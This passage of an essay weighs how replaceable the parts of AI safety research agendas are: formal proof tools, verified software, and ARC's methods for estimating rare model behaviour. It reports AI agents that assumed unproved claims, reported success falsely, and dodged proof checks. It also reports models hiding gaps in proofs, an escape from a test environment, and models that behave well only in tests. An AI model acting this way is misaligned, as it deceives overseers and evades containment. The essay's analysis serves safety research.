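For provers and autoformalizers, then, replaceability is probably close to 1. Lean was eleven years old when ARIA launched its programme. By early 2026, a prover did not need special training. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. If a prover has a standalone value of 3, as in the earlier worked example, and a replaceability of 0.95, finishing one adds only 0.15 to what a failed agenda leaves behind. Another basic proof checker would also add little, because several groups have already written independent ones.

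Buzzard's own project suggests that a finished proof is easier to replace than definitions others can build on and explanations people can follow. A British research council had given him £1 million over five years to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and then Anthropic did it in 11 days. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the grant still has a purpose because he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write that document. AI could mass-produce formal mathematics, but *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage if people do it badly.

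Three components of ARIA's programme could be similarly hard to replace. ARIA wants a system that stores and checks proofs far larger than today's. There is some demand for this, since Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. But AI systems can also shorten proofs, and a proof that is 200 times shorter puts much less load on the system that checks it.

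ARIA also wants tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Everyone who relies on AI-written proofs needs tools like these, so they would be highly valuable even if the rest of the agenda failed. But Lahiri works at Microsoft Research, so at least one large company is already interested. A replaceability of around a half seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

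The modelling language is probably the least replaceable of the three. Other projects are getting closer to it, such as a Lean library for economic theory and software that links Lean to a standard toolkit for building neural networks, but neither is designed to describe a power grid. Still, the lack of competitors may only mean that few people want such a language. ARIA hopes to find applications that would eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but this is only a target. Until a grid operator or manufacturer uses the language for its own reasons, a funder should assume its standalone value is modest.

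### Better provers and more capable AI

Proof tools can have negative standalone value if they make AI more capable. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* hoped that automated proving would make safety problems easier to understand, but saw no way to limit what superhuman mathematics might solve. The results of 2026 make this worry more serious. They also weaken the hope that theorem provers would stay narrow systems that know only mathematics, since Claude, a general-purpose model, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

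*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* gives a reason to want the tools anyway. It reports that when current AI models can't fully solve a problem, almost all of them hide or play down the gaps in their proofs, and it predicts that this will become harder to detect as models improve. A proof checker rejects a proof with gaps, however persuasive it is, so researchers who use AI to work on the theory of alignment would be much safer asking for formal proofs.

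This is a good argument for using proof checkers, but it doesn't address the worry about capabilities, because checking a proof only shows that one result is correct. It doesn't limit what else the model that found the proof can do, or what people do with the result.

A safety funder who supports another theorem prover probably does little harm or good, because AI companies will train on proofs with or without it. The modelling language could do more harm. If it worked, AI companies could automatically score designs for physical systems, as they now score proofs, and train models on those scores. A funder who values the language because others are unlikely to build it should give this harm more weight for the same reason.

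## Verified software

Outside mathematics, people mostly use proof tools to show that programs work. People have often used verified software without knowing anything about the project that produced it, so its history is a good test of how well a component keeps its value on its own. But most of that history comes from defence and computer-security research, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether better software security counts as safety value.

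### What a proof covers and what it takes on trust

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. If a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, whatever order the processor cores do their work in. The theorem also rules out many bugs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access. It does not guarantee that the computer will print anything, or that one program cannot spy on another.

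The main theorem about seL4, the best-known verified kernel, is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's specification allows everything its code can do. Further proofs establish that a program can't change or read data without permission. What has been proved depends on the processor. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 32-bit Arm version has the most complete set of proofs, while the x86 version has only the proof of functional correctness.

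Anyone who relies on such a proof still has to trust three things:

- The specification. A program can provably meet a specification that leaves out what the user wanted, as with the list program that always returned an empty list.
- The model of the hardware, and any code outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and devices that write directly to memory. The proofs also ignore secrets that leak through the timing of operations.
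- The proof checker. seL4's developers think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

Experience supports the developers' view. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe a test in which a researcher fed random programs to C compilers and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in an unverified part and in the hardware model. In six years of processor time, the test found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert, where those stages are verified, that it found in every other compiler.

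Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of their processor that let one core restore a memory mapping another core had deleted. They noticed it because they couldn't finish a proof. A model that leaves out some of the real processor's behavior wouldn't block a proof in this way, so they also ran small test programs on a real circuit board and in simulators, and checked that the model allowed every result they saw.

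### How the cost grows

Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built the seL4 kernel, initially verified 7,500 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took nine. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate that the work cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, but less than certifying software to the highest standard by conventional means. By then the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, partly because the team had added security properties.

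Larger programs take disproportionately more work to verify. Klein and colleagues found that proof length grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of definitions it uses. Specifications grow in proportion to code, and effort in proportion to proof length, so a program twice as large may take four times the work. They are cautious about this pattern, which fitted only about a quarter of some 200 other proof projects, although it fitted software proofs best.

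If the square rule holds, splitting a program into ten equal, independent parts would cut the work by nine-tenths. CompCert has more than ten separate stages and took three person-years. A kernel is harder to split because its parts depend on each other. The usual solution is to verify a small kernel and use it to control the rest of the software.

### The HACMS attack tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers developed their methods on open vehicles and then applied them to restricted military ones. The two aircraft were a commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A separate red team attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each of its three phases. The team typically had six weeks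 each time, with access to the documentation and all the source code. Physical attacks were out of scope, and everyone assumed the hardware worked correctly.

The Red Team easily took over the original quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of its software in a language that prevents memory errors, and proved that the new software would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, report that the Red Team could not break into the new version.

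The second phase was a harder test. Real vehicles contain software that nobody will ever verify, so the researchers added a Linux system running a camera application and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They gave the Red Team full administrator access to the Linux system. The Red Team destroyed the camera application mid-flight but could not break out of the Linux compartment or affect how the aircraft flew. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

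It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the new one had authentication and a better design as well as verified code. HACMS did not test a carefully built but unverified quadcopter for comparison. The Linux test is better evidence because the attackers started inside the machine and seL4 itself confined them there.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, praises the advances in security but describes vulnerabilities that remained in the vehicles. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. Attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the specification poorly modeled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope. Some non-expert users also thought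 the tools guaranteed more than they did.

Components of HACMS stayed in use after the programme ended. DARPA says that parts of the US government and defence and commercial companies now use HACMS tools. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page, DARPA chose HACMS in 2023 as its most impactful programme, looking back ten years. seL4 was older than HACMS, and Klein and colleagues explain that the team made it a general-purpose kernel so that one expensive proof could serve many kinds of system. By 2017 people were using it in space and in autonomous aircraft. An alignment programme could also design its components for general use, though they may then suit the original agenda slightly less well.

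### Project Everest

Project Everest is closer to a conjunctive agenda than HACMS, which did not need every one of its tools to work. Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria, Carnegie Mellon University and others began Everest in 2016 to build a verified replacement for the software behind HTTPS, which protects web connections. The replacement needed verified cryptography, verified parsers to read incoming messages, and a verified version of TLS, the protocol that browsers and servers use to agree on keys and encrypt traffic. The plan was for browsers and servers to use the replacement in place of their existing HTTPS software.

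The full benefit depended on all the parts because attackers need only one weak point. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers steal secret keys from web servers. The cause was a missing length check in the code that handled one type of TLS message, so perfect cryptography would not have prevented it.

Several parts shipped:

| Product | What it took from Everest | When |
|---|---|---|
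| Firefox | Cryptographic code, starting with a method for agreeing on keys | From 2017 |
| Linux kernel | Code for the same key-agreement method, used by the WireGuard private-network software | From 2020 |
| Python | Code for standard hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data | From 2023 |
| Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines | Parsers that check incoming network messages | By 2022 |

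Everest's whole stack never reached general use. Its TLS software remained a research prototype, and no major browser or web server adopted it. The parts that shipped were small and did the same job as existing code, whereas replacing an entire TLS system would have meant matching years of features and compatibility fixes. Everest's tools also turned the verified cryptography into ordinary C, so engineers at Mozilla could use it without learning the proof language.

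Some of the parts Everest shipped had close substitutes. Chrome uses verified arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography, a separate project at MIT, and Linux took its 32-bit key-agreement code from Fiat and its 64-bit code from Everest. Python uses the verified hash functions mainly when OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, doesn't supply them. Everest therefore had fallback value, but less than a list of the well-known products using its code would suggest. The Microsoft parsers may be the hardest part to replace, since they handle formats specific to Microsoft's own systems.

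### Verified software written by AI

AI has removed much of the labour that made verification expensive.

| Software | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first version | 7,500 verified lines | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including proof tools |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |
| Philipp's security software | 77,700 lines | 49,280 separate checks | About 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three modules |

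The xv6 project used AI agents to write proofs about existing code. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because writing a program and its proof together is easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in xv6 beyond fixing the 11 bugs they found. Whenever they changed the source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. But xv6 is tiny compared with Linux, which has tens of millions of lines.

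The agents needed a lot of guidance. The researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper, and they had to supply most of the useful abstractions themselves. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers found that their theorem about recovering from crashes was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document but did not raise it until they asked whether the work was finished.

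Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write cryptography and network software from scratch and verify it as they went. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's time. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, but the estimate rests on that single comparison. Most of the modules also have a weaker guarantee than seL4, because their proofs show only that they will not crash or read outside their memory, not that they compute the right answer.

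In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two inputs when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof passed, and Philipp found the mistake only when the program failed to communicate with a standard one. In another module an agent couldn't prove some claims, so it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents started excluding code from the proofs instead.

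Verifying whole projects is harder than verifying single functions. The benchmark *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on entire codebases, where a change in one file can break proofs in many others. But the specialised systems that researchers built for proving things about software may already be obsolete. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent did better than such systems.

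Verified programs become easier to replace as verification takes less work. If a company can produce a verified encryption module in a day, an agenda that produced one before failing has added very little, however useful the module is. Checked specifications should keep more of their value, because people still have to decide what the software ought to do. Verified designs for whole systems should too, since verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system, took two experts 102 days even with AI.

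### Demand from AI-driven attacks

In 2017 Fisher and colleagues wrote that turning a software flaw into a working attack took skills most people do not have. AI models now have those skills. Philipp argues that these models put defenders who rely on slow methods at a disadvantage, and gives this as a reason for the work. HACMS let its attackers study the source code for weeks, which was a severe test at the time. Because of AI, anyone who publishes code now has to expect that level of scrutiny.

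AI systems have also broken out of the software meant to contain them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) mentions a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program connecting it to the outside.

These are good reasons to want verified software, and Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries shows that at least one large company is spending money on it. But models that find flaws easily could also reduce demand, because developers can use them to find and fix their own bugs. That may be enough for a photo app, but it is less reassuring for a server that holds something worth stealing, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender missed.

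### Does it count as AI safety?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, is sceptical of formal verification as a route to safe AI. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds welcomed using AI to write verified software but denied that this could replace work on AI safety. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep building AI systems whose behaviour nobody can verify.

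Ammann responded to the talk and other criticisms in an online post, arguing that verified infrastructure would limit the damage that rogue AI systems, or people misusing AI, could do. Ammann also argued that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof could permanently prevent a kind of attack. When a commenter cited this part of the post, Hatfield-Dodds replied that improving software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one. The commenter answered that better security would still help people keep AI systems under control. Another commenter pointed out that even a well-behaved AI becomes dangerous if someone steals a copy and uses it for other purposes.

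Both sides are partly right, because verification stops some attacks and does nothing about others:

| Attack | Does verified software stop it? |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a coding error in a verified program | Yes, if the proof covers that kind of error and its assumptions hold |
| Spreading from one hacked program to the rest of the machine | Yes, with a verified kernel and the right permissions |
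| Reading secrets from the timing of operations | Usually not |
| Tricking an employee into revealing a password | No |
| Causing harm through actions the system permits | No |

Verified servers would block a thief who tries to steal model weights through a software flaw. But Klein and colleagues note that proofs do nothing about phishing, and an employee with permission to copy the weights doesn't need a software flaw. A determined state would look for the easiest route left, so verification helps against it only to the extent that the other routes are harder. An AI company would therefore also have to improve its staff security and access rules.

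The HACMS result also may not carry over to the computers that run AI, which depend on graphics processors that read and write memory directly. seL4's proofs apply only if such devices are absent or behave properly, so the software that controls them needs verification too, which is a much bigger job than securing a drone's camera.

Ammann's argument is stronger for AI systems that try to escape. A verified barrier could have prevented a breakout like the one in July if its specification covered the flaw. Alhindi used the seL4 kernel to separate AI agents from each other and from their tools. This cut the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks from 48% to 7%, but the kernel cannot check whether a permitted action is good. An AI could approve a fraudulent invoice or quietly sabotage research without breaking any rule the kernel enforces. Hatfield-Dodds is right about those harms, and even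 a perfectly secure data centre would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved.

A funder can credit verified software with safety value to the extent that it makes theft and escape harder. Most of it would exist anyway, because armies, banks and software companies want secure computers, so the usual discount for replaceability is large. The discount should be smaller for software that mainly AI developers need, such as verified barriers around agents and verified control software for graphics processors, although the largest AI companies have the money and motive to build those themselves.

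## Methods for estimating very rare behaviour

ARC's estimators are much further from practical use than verified software is. But they address a problem every company has before releasing an AI model, which is estimating how often the model will do something too rare to show up in tests.

### What a clean test result leaves open

The obvious method is to run the model on N inputs and count the failures. If the true probability is far below 1/N, the count is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a count of zero doesn't show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million. But at that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could fail about 3,000 times a day.

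Failure rates can also rise after release. People look for inputs that get around a model's safety training, including ones that would almost never come up by chance. A model might also behave well only while it appears to be in training. For the second case, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give any real situation at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution. The definition of "catastrophe" would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident.

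### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC hopes that knowledge of how a model works inside can replace most of the samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million runs, so three million are enough for all three. (That gives only about one hit per condition, so the answer would be rough, but a few hundred million runs would make it fairly precise.)

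David Matolcsi, the former ARC theorist who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, objects that the conditions may be correlated on real inputs, which can make the product badly wrong. Suppose one input in a billion describes an unusual situation in which all three conditions hold. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. Each condition still holds about once in a million inputs, so the three separate estimates hardly change. Three million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including any of the dangerous inputs.

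In its example, ARC assumes that someone has already established independence by studying the model, the checking program and the inputs. This is feasible for inputs such as strings of random bits, but not for what people type into a chatbot, so Matolcsi's objection is strongest for the systems people most want to check.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when its input starts with two particular words, and each word independently appears in its position once in a thousand inputs. The probability of misbehaviour is then one in a million.

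1. Change the distribution of inputs so that each of the two words appears half the time.
2. Run the model on inputs from the new distribution. A quarter of them now cause the failure.
3. Weight each failure by how much more likely the change made it. Here the failing inputs are 250,000 times more likely than before, so each counts as 1/250,000 of a failure.
4. Take the average. A quarter divided by 250,000 is one in a million, which is correct.

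Four hundred runs give an estimate that is usually within about 10% of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need more than a hundred million.

The hard part is finding a good new distribution, and Wu and Hilton tried two ways of doing this. The first calculates how much each word, in each position, raises the model's score for the unwanted output, makes the words that raise it more likely, and repeats. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss words that matter only in combination. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one word at a time and favouring inputs with a higher score for the unwanted output.

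Both methods must find inputs that cause the failure, and sometimes this is impossible in practice. For example, the function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input:

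1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the last step, in which the model scores every possible output.
2. Find the smallest departure from typical activations that would produce the unwanted output. This gives a direction.
3. Split each recorded set of activations into the part along that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² synthetic sets of activations, and count how many would produce the unwanted output.

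With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic sets, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion. But the method works only if the two parts vary independently, the same assumption as in ARC's three-condition example. It picks parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and scraps of Python code. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They allowed each method 65,536 runs. Both importance-sampling methods beat activation extrapolation.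 A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, did barely better than always guessing the same number.

### A second look in July 2026

This ranking depends heavily on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a score that is defined for zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. In their tests, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because it found no input that caused them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

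They also adapted a third method, multilevel splitting, from statistical physics. It starts with a large population of simulated activations. Each round discards those furthest from producing the unwanted output, copies the rest, moves the copies around at random and sets a stricter threshold for the next round. If half the population survives each round and it takes 30 rounds to reach the unwanted output, the estimated probability is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion.

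When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate. A company checking for catastrophes might prefer a method that overestimates, as long as it can tolerate the false alarms.

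These results are a long way from practical use. Splitting may find activations that no actual text would produce. The models are also tiny. A developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but a harmful plan carried out over many steps is much harder to define and sample. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain when they are very small. Parulekar and Liu calculate that at a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, which gives an error of around 48%.

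### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an estimator can use to predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time. ARC doesn't expect its estimators to beat sampling by much in every case, because some of what a network computes may be effectively random. It expects them to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and people may not be able to understand it.

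*Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 in 49% of cases, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. Suppose the difference arises because only the first ten bits affect the output. An estimator given this explanation can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer with far fewer runs.

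ARC requires the estimator to be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined the term, but its examples suggest a demanding standard. Suppose a structural argument implies an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its answer for those hundred inputs only, and would still estimate an average of zero for the rest until there was a reason to expect the same behaviour from them.

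An explanation could trivially satisfy the principle by containing the answer, so ARC's current version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A further version requires that an algorithm can find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the total computation, which ARC considers a small burden if it prevents a catastrophe.

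Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

### Cumulant propagation

The same paper tests ARC's most developed estimator, *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how much quantities vary and how they vary together, and third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness. For a bell curve, all cumulants above second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

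ARC applies the method to multilayer perceptrons. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then, in the usual version, replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator never runs the network on an input:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a bell curve.
2. At each multiplication, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step follows exact rules.
3. Where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, calculate the new cumulants with an approximate formula.
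4. Repeat to the end of the network and read off the averages.

The calculation is simple for a single number. If the number follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, replacing negative values with zero raises the average to 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Getting three reliable decimal places by sampling would take more than a million random draws.

The result is no longer a bell curve, since half its values are zero. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such numbers, and sums of many roughly independent numbers are close to a bell curve, especially in wide networks. Wu and colleagues find that tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

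Wu and colleagues' main theorem is that, at a fixed depth and for a small enough target error ε, cumulant propagation is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and cumulant propagation n/ε². The theorem covers networks whose layers apply polynomials and doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the advantage appears, so they also ran tests with the usual kind of layer. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time the new algorithms are often slower, because ARC has made little effort to optimise the code.

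The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network to output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the value exceeds 3. With the same amount of computation, sampling was limited to 5,695 runs, which made it useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

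All these networks had random weights. In a trained network, specific higher-order patterns that the algorithm doesn't track can matter much more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder, and it would need the structure-finding tools that ARC still lacks.

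### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Cumulant propagation also gets worse as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted outsiders to improve it, so in May 2026 it launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and predicts its average outputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

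The best methods in Phase 1, which used 32-layer networks, tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes a sampler that pairs each random input with its opposite and adjusts the whole set so that its overall spread is exactly right. On a public set of test networks, the sampler's error was about one-twentieth that of covariance propagation, the version of ARC's method that stops at second-order cumulants.

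The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (depth ÷ width)ᴷ. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which would make the limit on the error 512 times smaller for third-order cumulants (K = 3).

| Width | Hidden layers | Which did better |
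|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | Cumulant propagation, by about 1,000 times (Wu and colleagues) |
| 256 | 4 | Cumulant propagation, by about 10 to 100 times (Wu and colleagues) |
| 256 | 8 | Sampling, once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants (Wu and colleagues) |
| 256 | 32 | Variations on sampling (Phase 1) |
| 1,024 | 16 | Cumulant propagation, by about 200 times (one Phase 2 entrant) |

The last row comes from *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a solo entrant who was around tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget, with an error about 180 times smaller than that of ARC's example covariance method. The leading entries used less of the budget and were more accurate, but 504aldo did not know how they worked.

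AIcrowd closed submissions on 17 October and planned to decide the prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on unseen networks, not by the public leaderboard. The winners were due on 15 November. Phase 2 shows that outsiders can improve the method quickly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) added fourteen new write-ups in a single update in August. Whatever the final order, Phase 2 can't show that cumulants beat sampling in general, because the organisers chose a network shape that suits cumulants.

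Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. One of the largest improvements came from noticing that part of the fourth-order information is almost proportional to the covariances, which roughly halved the error without extra computation. Nobody has explained why this pattern holds in random networks, so it might not survive training. ARC had said before the contest that it was unsure whether entries written mainly by AI would teach it anything general.

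### Finding failures before release

Today, an AI company that wants to find rare failures in a new model has two main options, neither of which depends on ARC's mechanistic methods. It can have people or AI systems search for inputs that cause failures (red-teaming), which can prove that a failure exists but can't show how common it is. The company can also use a small test to forecast how often failures will occur.

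Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the second approach. For each test question, they estimate what fraction of the model's answers would be harmful if it were asked repeatedly. Most of the risk comes from a few questions for which this fraction is unusually high. They measure how the fraction rises from the worst 1% of questions to the worst 0.1%, and extend the trend to the worst 0.001%, which a company would expect to see only about once in 100,000 questions. They used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 samples, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts can be sensitive to which questions are in the test.

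*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasting with importance sampling. As Parulekar and Liu explain, the method is to alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered model, and reweight them to estimate how often the original would give them. The estimates for individual questions are then used to forecast the risk from new ones. If one question in 10,000 is riskier than some threshold, the chance that 10,000 new questions include at least one such question is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues tested the method on 7,725 questions (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), and estimates from 30% of the questions gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%.

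Unlike ARC's methods, these work on the language models that companies release, but they still rely on the model's behaviour in tests. ARC argues for looking inside the model because a very capable system may recognise a test and behave well throughout, leaving no trend to extrapolate. An estimator that worked on trained networks could catch this and would be hard to replace. But ARC can't build one without the structure-finding tools, so if the agenda fails because those tools never work, its estimators won't help estimate rare behaviour.

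### Training against failures

Developers already use adversarial training, which predates ARC's agenda, to train models to avoid rare failures. They search for inputs that cause the failures and add those inputs to the training data. Wu and Hilton show that importance sampling adds little to this, because its estimate comes from the failures that the search found. Training a model to lower that estimate therefore amounts to adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could in principle give a different signal, since it assigns a probability to a failure that nobody has found.

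Cumulant propagation could do this too. Its estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a training algorithm can adjust the weights to lower the estimate. Wu and colleagues used this approach to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it included no rare failure to remove and gives developers no reason to switch from ordinary training.

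The missing scoring function is a problem here too. ARC's proposed training scheme uses a separate AI system to judge whether each output is catastrophic, and *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter model might learn to fool the judge. Training against one forbidden output, such as a particular password, would avoid this problem, but ordinary filters already handle many such cases.

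### Uses outside AI safety

Engineers and scientists have long needed to estimate rare events, and AI safety has borrowed more methods from them than it has given back. Splitting came from physics, and other researchers had already used it in 2019 to test image-recognition networks. The forecasts from small tests use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict floods worse than any on record. Someone who wants to know how often a bridge or a power grid will fail already has these tools, and usually has a simulation to work with rather than a wide random network.

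The case for calling cumulant propagation new is stronger. The idea of calculating how uncertainty passes through a neural network goes back at least to 1999, and by 2022 another group had used the covariance version to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues extended it to any order for wide random networks and proved how the error shrinks. 504aldo reviewed about 25 related papers and found that work on networks with fixed weights had not gone beyond covariances. Safety funders also paid for much of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded ARC's paper, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) partly supported Parulekar and Liu.

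The higher-order version therefore seems much harder to replace than a theorem prover. But, as with ARIA's modelling language, it may lack competitors only because there is little demand for it. Its clearest users outside safety are researchers who study random networks for their own sake. An engineer who wants to know how sensor noise affects a trained network can use the covariance method or run the network many times, and has no reason yet to prefer ARC's algorithm.

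## Anomaly detectors

ARC also wanted to use its explanations of how models work to detect outputs that look good for unusual reasons. Nobody has built such a detector. Researchers have built simpler detectors that don't need ARC's theory, and these find some hidden behaviours easily but miss others almost completely. A developer who has even a few labelled examples of the bad behaviour can usually do better with an ordinary classifier.

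### The diamond and the camera

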